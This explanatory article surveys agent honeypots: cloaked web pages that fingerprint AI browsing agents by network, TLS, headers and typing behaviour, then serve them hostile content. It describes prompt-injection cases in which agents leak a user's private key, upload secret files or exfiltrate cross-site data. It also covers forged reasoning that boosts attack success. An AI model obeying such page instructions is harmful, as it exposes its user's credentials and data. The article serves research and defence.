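# Agent honeypots and the fingerprinting of AI browsing agents

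## What is an agent honeypot, and what does it need to know about its visitor?

An agent honeypot is a web page built to attract or recognise AI agents and to act on them. Its intended visitors are mostly browsing agents, in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a user's task. Some agent honeypots are defensive, some are research instruments, and some are hostile. A hostile honeypot shows people an ordinary page and shows agents a different one, with text meant to change what they do or report. To build one, an attacker needs a way to tell agents from people. It may also help to know which software drives the agent and which language model makes its decisions.

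### A visit to a documentation page

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to look up the documentation for a programming interface. The agent finds a site that has it and requests the page. Had the user opened the same address, the documentation would have appeared. A script on the server, however, examines the request, concludes that it came from an agent, and returns a page that demands authentication first. The agent must supply the value of an environment variable, a setting on the user's own machine that in this case holds a private key. An agent that complies hands over the key, receives the real documentation and summarises it. The user gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything. (The trick worked on all three models that Zychlinski tried, in a small test on an internal site.)

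Cloaking means serving different content at the same address depending on who appears to be asking, and spammers have long used it on search engines. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that a person who clicked on a cloaked search result landed on the page and could notice that something was off, whereas an agent's user receives only the agent's answer.

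Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* explains that when attackers hide instructions in a page that everybody receives, people will rarely notice the text but security systems can still find it. Zychlinski's design makes the trap hard for automated scanners to find too, because the server sends the clean page to known security crawlers and to any visitor it cannot identify. That default makes sense for an attacker, since missing an agent loses one opportunity, while mistaking a person for an agent may show the trap to someone who reports it.

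### The parts of a browsing agent

A browsing agent has a model, a framework, a browser and a host machine. The model chooses the next step. The framework, which some papers call the harness, is the software that shows the model the page and carries out its actions. Browser Use and Skyvern are two open-source examples. The browser is often a version of Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome. The host machine may be a server in a data centre or the user's laptop, where the agent can run as a browser extension or as part of a browser built around the agent.

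These parts work in a loop. According to *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), the framework passes the browser's current state to the model, the model replies with a command such as a click or typed text, and the framework executes the command through a browser automation tool. The cycle then repeats with the changed page. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 68 popular open-source projects and found that they share a sequence of interpreting the user's goal, perceiving the page, planning and acting. Implementations vary a good deal. In 85% of the projects, a language model first rewrites the user's request as a structured goal, while the rest forward the request unchanged.

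Wu and colleagues ran the same attacks against different pairings of framework and model, and found that the framework, the model and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects on the outcome. Two agents built on the same model can therefore respond differently to the same hostile page, so an attacker has a reason to care about the framework as well as the model.

An attacker's reach depends on the browser and the machine. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) notes that an agent in a user's everyday browser may have access to saved credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading a user's data on another, but an agent crosses that boundary as part of its ordinary work. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*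 that the products it examined automatically reused the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, for the agent's requests. In one of its attacks, hostile text led the agent to collect personal data from a second site where the user was logged in, then leak the data by opening a web address that contained it.

### Page code and screenshots

Agents read pages mainly as text, which can be the page's code or a structured version of it, or as screenshots. About 68% of the projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed can represent the page as text, about 40% can use images, and some can do both.

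Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sort well-known agents by how they read a page. Browser Use works mainly from page code. Skyvern and the computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work mainly from screenshots. Microsoft's AutoGen uses a variant of the text approach, the accessibility tree, which lists the page's buttons, links, headings and fields with their labels. An agent that reads screenshots sees roughly what a person would and may have to scroll to find a button. An agent that reads code may receive the whole page at once, including text that is off-screen or invisible to people.

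If an attacker sends everyone the same page, text hidden in the code will reach some agents but miss those that rely on screenshots. Cloaking loosens this constraint by giving agents their own version of the page. If no person will see that version, the hostile text can be in plain view, as the authentication demand was in Zychlinski's example.

### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

Browsing agents are one of several kinds of AI visitor to a website. A training crawler collects pages in bulk for building future models, and a search crawler collects them for an index. A fetcher downloads a page for a model to read, usually because a user has just asked a question. OpenAI's are called GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, respectively, and Anthropic's are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Each bot puts its name in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with a web request.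 OpenAI also publishes the network addresses its bots use, so a site can check whether a request using one of those names came from OpenAI.

Fetchers are technically simple. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) class ChatGPT-User with basic download tools that retrieve a page's raw code and cannot run its scripts. A site can recognise a fetcher that sends its real name, but it has no mouse movements or form entries to observe because fetchers don't produce any.

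Browsing agents run scripts, click and type, so they leave many more traces, but they often don't identify themselves. Anthropic gives the browsers it hosts for Claude a separate identity, Claude-Agent. But an agent that runs locally may send the same User-Agent header as an ordinary copy of Chrome, from its user's home connection. Wang and colleagues consider such agents indistinguishable from people by address and header alone, so much of the research uses other signals.

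The categories also differ in what a hostile page can achieve. Text that reaches a training crawler affects nobody unless a later model learns from it. A fetcher passes text to a model that is answering someone now, so the page can distort the answer. Whether the page can do worse depends on what else the model controls. For example, a coding assistant that only downloads pages and never clicks on anything is still exposed to the documentation trick if it can run commands on its user's computer.

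### Why a model can mistake page text for an instruction

The hostile text in these examples works by indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in content the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The payload is the part of the page meant to change what the agent does or reports.

A conventional program keeps its commands separate from its data, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, with special markers labeling the source of each part. Developers train models to give these sources different authority, so a model should use text labeled as a web page only as information and never follow instructions in it.

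Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why this often fails. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which source the model attributes a piece of text to. They trained the probes on identical neutral passages under different labels, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the labels. They then took a conversation that included a model's own reasoning and relabelled all of it as the user's words. In the model they studied most closely, the way the text sounded outweighed the new label, and the reasoning passages still registered as the model's own at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%.

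This carried over to behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page on a machine that also held a file of secrets. A fake user command in the page, telling the agent to upload the file, succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning in the target model's style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Rewording the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the style cut the success rate across the models from 61% to 10%.

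The models in these attack tests date from 2025 and none is current, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The probe results suggest that the risk of a successful attack rises as the text sounds more like a trusted source, whereas Trail of Bits states flatly that language models cannot distinguish data from instructions. The strongest forgeries also imitated a particular model's way of reasoning, which an attacker can do only after finding out or guessing which model is reading.

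### Three levels of identification

"Recognising an agent" can mean answering any of three questions, and studies that look similar often answer different ones:

- Is the visitor an agent or a human?
- Which framework or product is it?
- Which language model is in control?

The second and third questions concern attribution, which begins once the visitor is known to be an agent. An experiment's design determines which of them it can answer. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences they found among those three come from the frameworks. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead ran 14 models through one framework. They assumed that the site had already answered the first question by some other method.

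The levels are related. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that changing only the framework broke a classifier they had trained to recognise models, because a site always observes a model acting through some framework. A product name, however, can help identify the model. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product and presumably runs an OpenAI model, but users can connect Browser Use to models from many companies, so its name does not indicate which model is running.

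### From recognition to payload

Put together, a fully tailored attack has four steps.

1. Recognise. The server decides whether the visitor is an agent. Chen and colleagues group the available signals into four classes: the declared name and other headers, the network address, the technical characteristics of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time. A set of such traits that identifies a kind of visitor is a fingerprint.
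2. Attribute. The server estimates the framework or product, the model, or both.
3. Choose a payload. The attacker selects text suited to that visitor. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the model could draw on known attacks against it, or begin an automated search for a new one with far fewer possibilities to try.
4. Serve it. The agent gets the hostile page and everyone else gets the ordinary one.

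A honeypot needs only the first and last steps, recognition and serving. Zychlinski's demonstration used just those two and served every model the same trap, although the paper mentions fingerprinting the model as a way to refine the attack. Lugoloobi and colleagues stopped after attribution, because the adversary in their study watches and cannot alter the page. Evidence that one step works therefore doesn't show that the whole chain does.

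A site receives an agent's headers and connection details with the first request, but it can observe the agent's behaviour only as the agent acts. An attacker who relies on behaviour to identify the model may therefore have to serve a harmless page first and put the payload on a later one.

### Other things called honeypots

In computer security, a honeypot is traditionally a decoy system that defenders use to lure intruders and study or delay them. People writing about agents use the word, and related terms, for at least three things. One is the attacker's trap described so far. Another is a site owner's decoy against unwanted bots, such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected bots into machine-written pages that waste their time.

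The third is the researcher's honey site, an instrumented website that records how agents and people behave. Wang and colleagues gave every visitor in their study a private copy of the site at a random address and returned an error for any other address, so they knew who had produced each recording. Fayolle and colleagues set up nine servers with different anti-bot defences and sent agents to them. The recognition techniques are largely the same whatever the purpose, and an attacker can also use a method published to help site owners manage agent traffic.

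### Where the idea came from

Zychlinski's paper appeared in August 2025 and joined two older practices, browser fingerprinting and cloaking, into an attack on agents. In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind placed it in a wider scheme. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, define a trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that interacts with it, and they sort traps by the part of the system under attack:

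| Class of trap | Target |
|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives |
| Semantic manipulation | How it reasons |
| Cognitive state | What it remembers and learns |
| Behavioural control | What it does |
| Systemic | How many agents behave together |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent |

Franklin and colleagues place traps that depend on the visitor under content injection and call them "dynamic cloaking". They describe a payload that is absent from the page's initial code and that the server adds after detecting interaction patterns common to agents. The placement is slightly awkward, because cloaking is a delivery method and could carry a payload from several of the other classes, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap.

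The evidence behind the six classes is uneven. For dynamic cloaking, the taxonomy relies on Zychlinski's paper, which reports a demonstration on a test site, not observations of hostile sites in use. The taxonomy describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, writing that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The two statements are compatible only because a proof of concept can be very small.

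Franklin and colleagues also warn that if rules required agents to disclose their identity when they access content, a hostile site could use the disclosure to send them tailored payloads without having to fingerprint them.

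## How far does it resemble browser fingerprinting and search-engine cloaking?

An agent honeypot uses techniques from browser fingerprinting to recognise visitors and techniques from cloaking to choose what to show them. These techniques need little change, but the aims differ, and some well-known findings about people's browsers are reversed for agents.

### How browser fingerprinting works

A website normally recognises a returning browser by a cookie, which the user can delete. Every site also receives details of the browser's version and settings, and the combination can be rare enough to identify the browser without storing anything on the user's machine.

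*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) measured how rare these combinations are. For about three weeks, a test site run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recorded eight measurements from each visitor who agreed to a test: the User-Agent header, the Accept headers (which list the formats and languages a browser will take), screen resolution, time zone, installed plugins, installed fonts, whether cookies were on, and a partial test for other kinds of tracking storage. Of 470,161 browsers, 83.6% had a fingerprint that was unique in the sample, rising to 94.2% among those with the Flash or Java plugins.

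Eckersley expressed identifying power in bits. If a proportion P(f) of browsers have the fingerprint f, then observing f gives

I(f) = −log₂ P(f)

bits of information, which is called the surprisal. Each bit halves the number of browsers that could be the one in question, so a trait that one browser in eight shares is worth 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all browsers:

H = −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f)

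EFF explains the figure in bits as a measure of how large a crowd the information could pick someone out of. Eckersley's fingerprints carried at least 18.1 bits, meaning that at best one in 286,777 other browsers would share the fingerprint of a browser picked at random. The true figure could be higher, because a sample of 470,161 browsers cannot yield more than log₂(470,161), or 18.8 bits, however varied the browsers are.

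The plugin list averaged 15.4 bits, the fonts 13.9 and the User-Agent header 10.0. All eight measurements add up to about 56 bits, but that total overstates their combined information because surprisals add only when traits are independent. Contradictions between traits can also be revealing. Eckersley noticed 378 browsers whose User-Agent header identified them as iPhones but which had Flash, a plugin iPhones did not support. A site could look for similar mismatches in an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser.

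### Less unique, but still trackable

*Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018), a later study of a general audience, found a much smaller share of fingerprints to be unique. It used 2,067,942 fingerprints collected from a weather page and a political news page on one of France's 15 most popular websites. Only 33.6% were unique, and 18.5% on mobile devices, even though the study recorded 17 attributes, compared with Eckersley's eight.

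Part of the drop comes from sample size, since a fingerprint is more likely to have a match in a larger sample. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew samples the same size as an earlier study's 118,934 fingerprints, 56% of personal computers and 29% of mobile devices were unique, compared with 89.4% of all devices in the earlier study, so sample size doesn't explain the whole drop. The earlier study's visitors, like Eckersley's, had come to a site about fingerprinting, and plugins had been disappearing from browsers between the two studies. The French visitors were also unusually alike in some respects, such as time zone, which 98% of them shared.

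A unique fingerprint is of limited use for tracking if it soon changes. *FP-STALKER* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,905 browser installations whose owners had added an extension that sent in a fingerprint every four hours. Half the installations changed their fingerprint in less than five days. A fingerprint changes when, for example, a software update alters the User-Agent header or an external monitor alters the screen resolution.

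Vastel and colleagues' algorithm compares each new fingerprint with those on record to determine whether it is a changed version of a known one or belongs to a new browser. One variant uses fixed rules about which traits can change and how, and the other adds a machine-learning model. The researchers could follow a browser for 54 days on average, and 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. Tracking was probably easier than it would be on a popular website, because 99% of the fingerprints in their data were each unique to one browser installation.

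### Recognising a kind of visitor takes less information

Identifying one browser among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits of information. An attacker who wants to know which of seven equally likely agent products is visiting needs only about 2.8 bits.

| Task | Possibilities | Most bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single out one browser in the French sample | 2,067,942 | 21.0 |
| Tell 14 language models apart | 14 | 3.8 |
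| Tell seven agent products apart | 7 | 2.8 |
| Tell an agent from a person | 2 | 1.0 |

These figures are maximums, reached only when all the possibilities are equally likely. If one product accounted for 70% of agent visits and the other six for 5% each, the average uncertainty would be about 1.7 bits. The figures also depend on every visitor belonging to a known class, which may not be true on a real site.

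The number of bits measures how much an attacker has to learn, but not how easily. The time zone supplied 3 bits in Eckersley's sample, but it doesn't help identify an agent product that runs in every time zone. By contrast, the browser property navigator.webdriver can supply at most one bit, yet that bit may reveal that software is driving the browser. Zychlinski lists the property among the common signs of automation, and automation software often leaves it set to true.

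This sort of recognition can require very little data. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for a financial company's fraud checks, designed to catch criminals who load a victim's stolen browser profile into a specially modified browser. The tool tests whether the browser's built-in JavaScript functions match those of the browser named in the User-Agent header. It collects 1 kilobyte in 6 milliseconds, compared with 23 kilobytes in 51 milliseconds for FingerprintJS, a popular fingerprinting tool, and the data are deliberately too coarse to track anyone.

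In four and a half months, the tool flagged 897 of about 205,000 sessions. Criminals used 2% of the flagged sessions to take over an account within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions, so a mismatch was a weak sign of fraud. Kalantari and colleagues also found that the model needed retraining after about three months as new browser versions came out. A site that classifies agents would presumably need similar retraining, although only once for each product update that reaches all copies at the same time.

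Fingerprinting exposes people because their browsers differ, but it exposes agents because copies of the same product look alike, as Zychlinski argued and later experiments have measured. Eckersley found that cloned machines, such as office computers with identical software, were fairly resistant to identification, and the largest group of identical mobile fingerprints in the French study had 13,241 members. Belonging to such a group protects a person, but it doesn't protect an agent if the attacker is willing to attack every member. An agent that runs in its user's everyday browser may be exposed in both ways, since the browser's settings can identify the user while the agent's behaviour reveals the product.

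### Cloaking from search spam to phishing

People who sell higher search rankings have used the word "cloaking" since at least 1999, according to *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011). The text that ranked best was often very different from the page a firm wanted to promote, so firms sent one version to search engines' crawlers and another to people.

Wu and Davison's *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005) was the earliest study of cloaking that Wang, Savage and Voelker knew of. Wu and Davison downloaded two sets of pages, posing first as a crawler and then as a browser, and estimated that 3% of one set and 9% of the other used some kind of cloaking. They checked a sample of the cloaked pages from the second set by hand, and nearly a third appeared to be aimed at manipulating rankings. A difference between two copies of a page is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Sites have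 ordinary reasons to vary a page, such as fitting it to a phone's screen, and many pages change from minute to minute. Wu and Davison's later paper, *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, concentrated on differences in meaning that deceive a search engine's ranking algorithm.

By 2011 scammers were using cloaking to deliver fraud. That May, Wang, Savage and Voelker searched Google for a celebrity's Twitter account and found a result whose excerpt and preview looked relevant. When they clicked on it from a Windows computer, they reached a fake antivirus page. When they went back with a crawler's User-Agent header, the site sent them to its harmless home page. They concluded that the site was checking for Google's network addresses and showing a page full of search terms only to the real crawler.

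The same researchers checked more than 47 million search results over five months. The rate of cloaking varied so much between searches that a single figure for the whole web would mean little. On Google, cloaked pages averaged 9.4% of results for pharmaceutical searches, but only 1.1% for trending topics during the first two months. For "viagra 50mg canada" it was 61%. The researchers suggest that cloakers had more time to push their pages up the rankings for drug searches because those search terms stay the same.

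Cloaking can also hide a page from the people and programs that look for abuse. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes spammers who showed harmless content to anyone who opened a URL directly instead of clicking on a search result, to evade investigators and scanners. Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords, cloak for the same reason. Zychlinski explains that a server can compare each visitor's IP address with a list of addresses belonging to security companies and data centres, and send anyone on the list a harmless page. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have also found cloaking logic running in the visitor's browser.

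### The signals that cloakers paid for

Criminals could buy this capability ready-made. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages, priced from $167 to $13,188, through underground forums and analyzed how they worked. The table covers the six most sophisticated packages.

| Signal | What the software checks | Packages with it, of six |
|---|---|---|
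| Network address | Whether it is on a list of known crawlers | 6 |
| User-Agent header | Whether it contains a crawler's name | 6 |
| Referrer header | Whether the visitor came from a search engine | 6 |
| Reverse DNS | Whether the address belongs to a search company's domain | 4 |
| Location | Which country the visitor is in | 4 |
| JavaScript | Whether the visitor runs scripts | 3 |
| Search terms | Whether they match what the page is selling | 2 |
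| Time window | Whether the visitor has been there recently | 2 |
| Order of actions | Whether the visitor clicks through the pages in sequence | 2 |

Three packages used the same subscription list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. Another package had a list of more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and some universities.

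The packages made little use of the finer measurements in the fingerprinting literature, such as font lists and screen sizes. Invernizzi and colleagues reason that the sellers needed only something that worked and had no reason to adopt anything more complex without outside pressure. The simple checks did work to some extent. In searches for luxury goods, 11.7% of the top 100 results cloaked against Google's crawler, as did 4.9% of the advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. The researchers chose these categories because cloakers favour them. Attackers who target agents may likewise rely on declared names and network addresses for as long as those catch enough visitors.

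### Where the comparison breaks down

Search fraudsters showed crawlers a page designed to rank well and showed people the scam. Phishing sites also hide the trap from automated visitors, giving scanners a harmless page. An agent honeypot reverses the phishing arrangement by showing the trap to the AI agent and the harmless page to people.

A search scam made money only if a person eventually saw the fraudulent page, and Chen and colleagues observe that the older detection methods all assume a person will see it. The search engine also showed an excerpt of what its crawler had received. Wang, Savage and Voelker tested for cloaking partly by looking for mismatches between that excerpt and the page, but an agent's user has neither to check.

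The reversal also means that detecting an agent honeypot may require a more convincing imitation than detecting search-engine cloaking. Wang, Savage and Voelker did not need to imitate Google's crawler perfectly. If a site detected their fake crawler and sent it a harmless page, their visit as an ordinary user would still receive the scam, and the two copies would differ. In a sample of 20,000 cloaked URLs, more than half checked whether a crawler's IP address really belonged to Google, and the method caught all of those. An agent honeypot, however, could send a poor imitation of an agent the same harmless page it sends an ordinary browser, so the copies would match and the investigator would miss the honeypot.

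The other difference is what the attacker can do with the visitor. Fingerprinting a person's browser lets a site track that person, which requires a lasting identifier or an algorithm that can follow its changes. Manipulating a search crawler gets a page a better ranking than it deserves, but a person still has to click on the result for the fraud to work. A hostile page can steer a browsing agent during the visit, so the attacker does not have to recognise the agent again later or on another site.

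## How can a site tell which agent framework is visiting?

A web server receives information about a visitor in stages. It first gets the network address and the opening of the encrypted connection, then the request and its headers. If the visitor runs scripts, the page can then read the browser's properties and record typing, scrolling and clicks. A framework can leave traces at each stage because its developers choose the browser, write the code that generates keystrokes and, for a hosted agent, choose the machine it runs on.

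Most of the evidence comes from three experiments in 2026, each on the researchers' own website. Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven short test pages and recorded the visits with a system they call MARK. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. In the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread. Fayolle and colleagues asked six agents to fill in a three-field form.

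| | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern | OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern |
| Agent visits | 180 (30 each) | 7,000 (1,000 each) | 1,079 |
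| People | 30 volunteers | 56 students | The researchers themselves |
| Signals | Timing, connection, headers, behaviour | Browser properties, behaviour | Address, connection, headers, browser properties |

OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers built around an agent. Meta's Manus is a hosted agent, and Claude for Chrome is a browser extension. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Crawl4AI is closer to a conventional crawler, with a language model added to extract content.

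### Declared name and network address

The User-Agent header is the easiest signal to read and the easiest to change. Of the agents Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself in a way a site could check, using two extra headers that carry a cryptographic signature.

An ordinary-looking User-Agent header can still narrow the possibilities. In the same study, Skyvern was the only agent that used Microsoft Edge, so a visit from Edge pointed to Skyvern. But when Kang and colleagues ran Skyvern, its header listed Chrome, and AutoGen was the agent whose header usually listed Edge. A rule learned from one study would therefore mislabel both agents in the other. The results probably differ because the researchers used different versions or deployments of Skyvern.

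The network address mainly helps identify hosted agents, since a local agent uses its user's own connection. ChatGPT Agent always reached the honey sites through Cloudflare's network in the European Union. The hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern came from 35 and 34 networks, respectively, because both companies route traffic through residential proxies, home internet connections that make the traffic look like it comes from home users. With address data alone, Fayolle and colleagues' classifier identified the right tool 59.6% of the time. Many of its mistakes involved local agents, which had all run on the same connections.

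### The TLS handshake

Before a browser requests an encrypted page, it uses a protocol called TLS to agree with the server on how to encrypt the connection. The browser first sends an unencrypted message, the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. The contents depend on the program's TLS library, which differs between Chromium, Firefox and simple download tools.

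Two common methods condense the TLS ClientHello message into a short fingerprint. JA3 hashes the values in the order they arrive. Chrome now shuffles its TLS extensions, which gives a single browser many JA3 fingerprints, so the newer JA4 sorts the lists first. A typical JA4 from Chrome begins with t13d1516h2, which stands for a TCP connection, TLS 1.3, a named server, 15 cipher suites, 16 extensions and HTTP/2. Two hashes of the sorted lists follow.

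Most frameworks drive an ordinary Chromium browser, so they produce Chromium's handshake. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 different JA4 values, and the local agents' values mostly matched those of the researchers' own copies of Chrome. JA4 alone gave 45.4% accuracy. The same browser's value also changes when it resumes an earlier session or switches to QUIC, a faster alternative to TCP.

Hosted agents were easier to recognise. Every ChatGPT Agent connection had the same JA4 fingerprint, with 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions. No other tool in the study produced it, so the classifier could identify ChatGPT Agent perfectly from that value.

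Kang and colleagues got a very different result for the ChatGPT agent they tested. Its connections were almost identical to those of Claude and Gemini, and the researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that all three ran in a similar test browser. The researchers say they used a default Chromium-based browser, and the Claude agent they tested is a computer-use tool for developers, who normally supply the browser. If that is right, the match would disappear for agents that each company hosts on its own machines.

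Their strongest TLS signal, the order in which an agent lists its ciphers, has a similar weakness. AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT listed ChaCha20 first, while Browser Use and Skyvern listed AES first, and each agent kept to its order in at least 93% of connections. JA4 discards this order by sorting the ciphers, so MARK reads it from the raw message. However, Chromium chooses the order by checking whether the machine has hardware support for AES, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference probably reflects the host. Browser Use would presumably list ChaCha20 first on a machine without that support. The signal could still help identify a hosted product whose operator always uses the same kind of machine.

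### HTTP/2 settings

Once the connection is encrypted, a modern browser usually uses HTTP/2, which carries many requests over one connection. The browser first sends its settings, such as how much data the server may send before it must wait for permission to continue. It can also give each request a priority weight from 1 to 256. Researchers at the network company Akamai showed in 2017 that these choices reveal which client software is connecting.

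All six agents in the MARK experiment used much the same settings, except for the weight on the third request of a connection, which was 220 for Browser Use and 256 for the rest. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a slightly different build of Chrome or to the operating system. But a weight indicates the priority of a particular file, so Browser Use's third request may instead have been for a different kind of file, in which case the number would vary from site to site.

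A framework is also easier to recognise when part of it bypasses the browser. In 13% of Skyvern's connections, the basic request fields were in an order that no other agent used, which suggests that a second program downloads some things directly. About 3% of AutoGen's connections offered 31 cipher suites, roughly twice as many as Chromium. Fayolle and colleagues observed OpenClaw fetching a page through a Python library, with the same JA4 as the command-line tool cURL. These traces come from the framework's own code, so they are better evidence of its identity than the cipher order. But they appear in only a minority of connections, so a site that receives only one or two connections may miss them.

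### Headers that contradict each other

Several headers in a browser's request describe the same facts, and in an unmodified browser they agree. A framework that overrides one of them, or runs the browser in an unusual mode, can leave a contradiction. Kang and colleagues compared four such signs:

| Share of requests | AutoGen | Browser Use | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | Skyvern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
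| Sec-Ch-Ua header names Headless Chrome | 93% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept-Language header present | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| User-Agent contradicts Sec-Ch-Ua | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sec-Fetch headers break the expected rules | 0% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutoGen's User-Agent header usually named Edge as the browser, but its Sec-Ch-Ua, a newer header that also names the browser, named Headless Chrome. Headless Chrome is Chrome running without a visible window, which is convenient on a server and rare on a person's computer.

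The Sec-Fetch headers describe what a request is for and what triggered it. An image embedded in a page, for example, should never carry the value for a request that came from outside any page. Most of Browser Use's requests broke rules of this kind. One rule seems too strict, because it treats any page visit without the marker for a user's click as a violation. A script can open a page without a click, so a missing marker is better evidence of automation than of headers a real browser couldn't send. This hardly matters to a site trying to recognise Browser Use, as long as other software doesn't behave the same way.

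The table also shows the limits of header checks. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have identical rows, and Skyvern looks almost like a person's browser.

Kang and colleagues report another header signal, but it is doubtful. A browser normally sends its headers in a fixed order, but all six agents appeared to use a new order on nearly every page visit. AutoGen, for example, produced 199 different orders in 200 visits. The researchers conclude that agents rearrange their headers as they reason about the task. This is hard to believe, because the browser assembles the headers and the language model normally doesn't handle them.

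The logging software is a more likely cause. MARK's server is written in Go, whose standard web library stores headers in a structure with no fixed order, so reading them back gives a different sequence each time. Kang and colleagues say that people's browsers keep a stable order, but they give the number of orders only for the agents. If the 30 volunteers' visits through the same server also looked shuffled, the logging would be the cause. Even if this is a mistake, it has little effect on the main result. As described below, the score for headers fell only slightly when the researchers removed header order and several other features that could reveal the machine or network.

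### Browser properties

A script on the page can read the usual browser-fingerprinting properties, including the number of processor cores and the permissions the browser has granted. Hosted agents stand out because every copy runs on a nearly identical virtual machine. Wang et al. and Fayolle et al. independently found that ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a real computer. Manus consistently had 6 cores, 4 GB of memory, a screen of 1280 × 1100 pixels and no installed fonts.

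A local agent inherits the properties of its user's computer unless the framework changes them. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints. Skyvern's differed because it replaced some of the real values. It reported a screen size of 1920 × 1080 and New York time, while the other agents on that Mac reported 1440 × 900 and Los Angeles time. It reported the same replacement values on Linux. Values meant to make an agent look standard can therefore help a site identify its framework.

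Stealth features can also help a site identify the framework. Crawl4AI replaces the browser version in its User-Agent header with an older one, but a script can detect the mismatch by reading the real version from another browser property. In stealth mode, it also gave the state of the notification permission as "default", a value browsers don't use for that state.

Classifiers using browser properties reached an F1 score of about 0.82 in the FP-Agent study and 0.93 in the honey-site study. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine missed cases with false alarms. The lower score came mainly from the classifier confusing Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another. When agents shared a fingerprint, Wang and colleagues' classifier chose the agent that had produced it most often in the training data.

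Fayolle and colleagues could separate Browser Use from Claude on the same machine, probably because their script also checked the browser's permissions. Most were set to "denied" in Browser Use, while Claude's were closer to those of a person's browser. The higher score may therefore reflect a better choice of properties, although the two studies also tested different agents.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking

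Agents that use the same browser still fill in forms with different code. In the FP-Agent study, the most informative measurement was whether a visitor pasted text. The table shows how each agent entered text, the average time in milliseconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, and the average time a key stayed down.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Between keys (ms) | Key held (ms) |
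|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly keystrokes | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for the last 20 characters, direct insertion before that | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or keystrokes when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pastes by script, after Ctrl+A on Windows | – | 3.0 |
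| Atlas | Pastes by script | – | – |

Wang and colleagues traced some of these patterns to source code. Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a delay of 10 milliseconds, close to the measured 9.5. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded quite different timings. The researchers think the browser was queuing the events and processing them in bursts. If so, the measured timings could change with the speed of the machine, even if the framework stayed the same.

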